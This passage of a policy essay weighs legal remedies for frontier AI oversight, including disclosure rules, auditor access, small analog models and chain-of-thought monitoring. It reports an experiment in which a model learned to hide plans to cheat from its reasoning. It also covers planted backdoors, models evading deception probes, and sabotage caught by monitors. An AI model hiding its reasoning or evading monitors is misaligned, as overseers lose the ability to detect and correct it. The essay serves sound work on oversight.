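Ohm's mechanism may work less well for safety duties than for surveillance powers. Police who want a power the old law doesn't cover have a strong reason to ask for a new one. When a safety duty goes out of date, the companies it used to bind have no such reason, and the people it protected may not notice. The outdated rule may also stay in force, as Utah's signature law did for about a decade. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that many state AI laws and bills lack sunset clauses, and quotes Amodei's warning that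 it is easy "to set rules about the wrong things" when technology moves fast. Lawmakers would be more certain to reconsider a rule if it had an expiry date than if it merely became obsolete.

### Disclosure duties

Amodei's original remedy can now build on existing law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's approach, takes effect in January 2027. Neither law specifically requires a company to disclose whether it has examined a model's internals.

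Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but wanted developers to give more detail about their tests. When it announced *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic noted that California and New York already require some of the disclosure it proposes. The proposal would add regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

A small amendment could make these laws more useful for interpretability. It would require each developer to state whether it had examined the model's internals, which method it used, what it found, and how often the method misses known problems. A company with a very different architecture could describe whatever method it used instead, so the duty would be neutral. The amendment would add little work, because these companies already publish long reports about their models.

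The likely failure is selective disclosure. Sharkey and colleagues warn that companies can use partial transparency to mislead. They cite a 2023 submission to the British parliament in which Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, falsely claimed that recent advances had resolved the black-box problem. Requiring companies to report the miss rate would make such claims harder to make, though a company could still choose easy problems to measure it on.

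Congress could also override the state laws before anyone has built a replacement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules, found that the proposal describes preemption of state law in far more detail than it does measurement methods or the institutions that would assess companies.

### Specific guidance beneath a neutral statute

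Aviation regulators leave the general rules alone and add a supplement for each technique. The AI Office could similarly publish guidance on what an internal analysis must contain to count as a rigorous evaluation. For example, a company might have to fix its metric in advance, run the same method on a network with random weights, and report how many planted problems the method found. A company that didn't use interpretability could ignore the guidance.

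The guidance would mainly require expert time, which the AI Office has little of. Many of the experts work for the companies that the guidance would affect. Sharkey and colleagues note that private research teams strongly influence the field, publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest. The guidance could therefore end up describing one company's tools, and competitors might feel obliged to copy them.

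The guidance could also go out of date within a year, but that is less serious than an outdated statute because the office can revise guidance without new legislation. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* recommends flexible, lightweight standards of this kind, which can change as companies and governments agree on best practice. A simpler step would be to add interpretability to the Code's list of example methods. This would take almost no work, but it would change little unless the office explained what credit a company could earn.

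### Accepting methods in advance

A regulator could offer that credit by qualifying a method for a narrow use, as the FDA does with medical measuring tools. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei makes a good argument for doing this early, though he applies it to drugs. He wants medical regulators to decide now under what conditions they would accept AI simulations in place of some experiments, so that companies can use the simulations as soon as they work. The AI Office could likewise announce what detection rate, on which collection of test models, would justify a smaller safety margin. Developers would then know what to aim for, and legislators would have an answer to Amodei's question about what a law should require.

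The difficulty is getting someone to pay for the trials. Suppose a trial costs €5 million and would save each of ten companies €1 million in other testing. Together they would save €10 million, but no single company would pay for the trial, because its competitors could use the qualified method for free. Public money or a levy on developers could fund the trials.

A qualified method might also stop working because companies rely on it. If a probe for deception became the accepted test, a developer might keep adjusting a model's training until the probe stopped detecting deception, perhaps without intending to cheat. The model might then be more honest, or it might represent deception in a way the probe doesn't detect. A regulator would need to keep some test models secret and let each qualification expire when training methods change substantially.

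### Guaranteed access for auditors

The Code gives evaluators access to activations before release only "as appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to the developer. Some companies voluntarily go further. Anthropic has given a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. A bill in Massachusetts would require developers to have independent evaluators assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. How much those evaluators could learn would depend on their access.

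The law could guarantee that qualified auditors can run their own code on a model's weights and activations while the weights stay on the developer's computers. This would still take computing power and staff time, and every additional person with access makes theft somewhat easier. Auditors also need the skill to use what they see. In AuditBench, tools that used the models' internals often did no better than ordinary questioning.

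Confidentiality could make the results less useful. Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators could publish their concerns but not proprietary details such as the model's architecture or size. Other researchers might need some of those details to repeat an analysis of the model's activations. A regulator could require the full results in confidence, provided it employed someone who could check them.

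Despite these problems, guaranteed access is probably the best of the remedies, because it would be useful even if interpretability proves less informative than hoped. Auditors with the weights can also fine-tune the model or search for inputs that make it fail, which gives a regulator behavioural evidence it already knows how to use. The law can keep the guarantee neutral by granting access to a system's internal state without naming an architecture.

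### Small public versions of private models

Researchers outside the leading companies usually cannot study the most capable models. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every company releasing a frontier model should also publish a small relative of it. This "analog" would have between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the original's parameters, learn from the same data, and imitate the larger model through distillation. The company would release its weights within one to three months of deploying the original. All four authors work at Martian, an AI company.

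The proposal depends on whether findings transfer from the small model to the large one. In one experiment, researchers planted a backdoor, a harmful behaviour set off by a particular trigger, in models of different sizes. They suppressed it by steering a model with half a billion parameters, then translated that intervention for models with 1.5 and 3 billion. In the larger models, the trigger went from working nearly every time to working less than 5 per cent of the time. In another experiment, steering carried over from a model with 1 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

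These results are encouraging, but the larger models were at most eight times the size of the smaller ones. Under the proposal, the original would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models, and that research on transfer is at an early stage. Finding no problems in the analog would therefore be poor evidence that the original is safe. The analog would mainly be useful for developing methods, which someone with access to the original would then have to test again.

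They estimate the cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, or about 0.1 per cent of a frontier model's training budget. This looks too low if the analog learns from the same data. The computation needed to train on the same text is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so an analog with 0.5 to 5 per cent of the frontier model's parameters would cost about $500,000 to $5 million on a training budget of $100 million, which a frontier developer could still afford.

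Competitors could also learn about the original's design from the analog, and criminals could use it to work out how to get past the original's safeguards. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security evaluation before release, but nobody can recall published weights if that evaluation misses something. Researchers can already study capable open models such as Llama, which reduces the benefit of analogs. The proposal's first year includes a voluntary trial with a few companies, which would show whether analogs add enough to justify a mandate.

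### Rules to keep reasoning readable

A person or another program can read a model's reasoning traces for signs of trouble. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), call this a fragile opportunity and urge developers to track how useful the traces remain for monitoring. The traces could become less useful in at least two ways. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, and it learned to cheat without mentioning them. Researchers at Meta had already trained a model to carry part of its reasoning forward as activations instead of readable text.

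A legislature could respond by requiring all advanced models to reason in readable text. Monitors would keep an easy source of evidence, and developers could not discard it for a small gain in speed. But this is the kind of design requirement that neutral drafting is meant to prevent. If a new architecture reached the same answers without readable text and with a fifth of the computation, the law would keep it off the market even if its developers had found a better way to monitor it. Companies in other countries could still adopt the architecture. The rule might also preserve text that no longer reflects the model's computation.

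Interpretability research already depends on today's designs in a similar way. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the vast majority of studies cover just three families of models, although some methods have transferred to newer architectures. A law that locked in the current architecture would protect the investment in existing methods but reduce the incentive to develop ones that work more widely.

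A ban on penalising models for what they write in their reasoning would interfere less with design, since it restricts one training practice and leaves developers free to choose the architecture. It would be hard to enforce because a regulator would need detailed training records. Developers might also weaken the reasoning as evidence indirectly, for example by rewarding answers that users like when those users can see the reasoning.

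A performance requirement for monitoring would avoid much of the lock-in. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's reasoning catches 90 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage. The company then switches to an architecture with less readable reasoning, and the monitor catches only 40. The company could release the new model if other methods caught at least 50 of the 60 attempts the monitor missed. Probes on the model's activations might do this, so the rule would give the company a reason to pay for interpretability without mentioning it. The weakness, as with other tests that use planted problems, is that real sabotage may be harder to catch than the planted attempts.

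If legislators do not trust such measurements yet, they could require readable reasoning for two years and let the rule expire unless they vote to renew it. This would limit the harm from lock-in, though companies might hesitate to invest in other architectures while renewal was possible.
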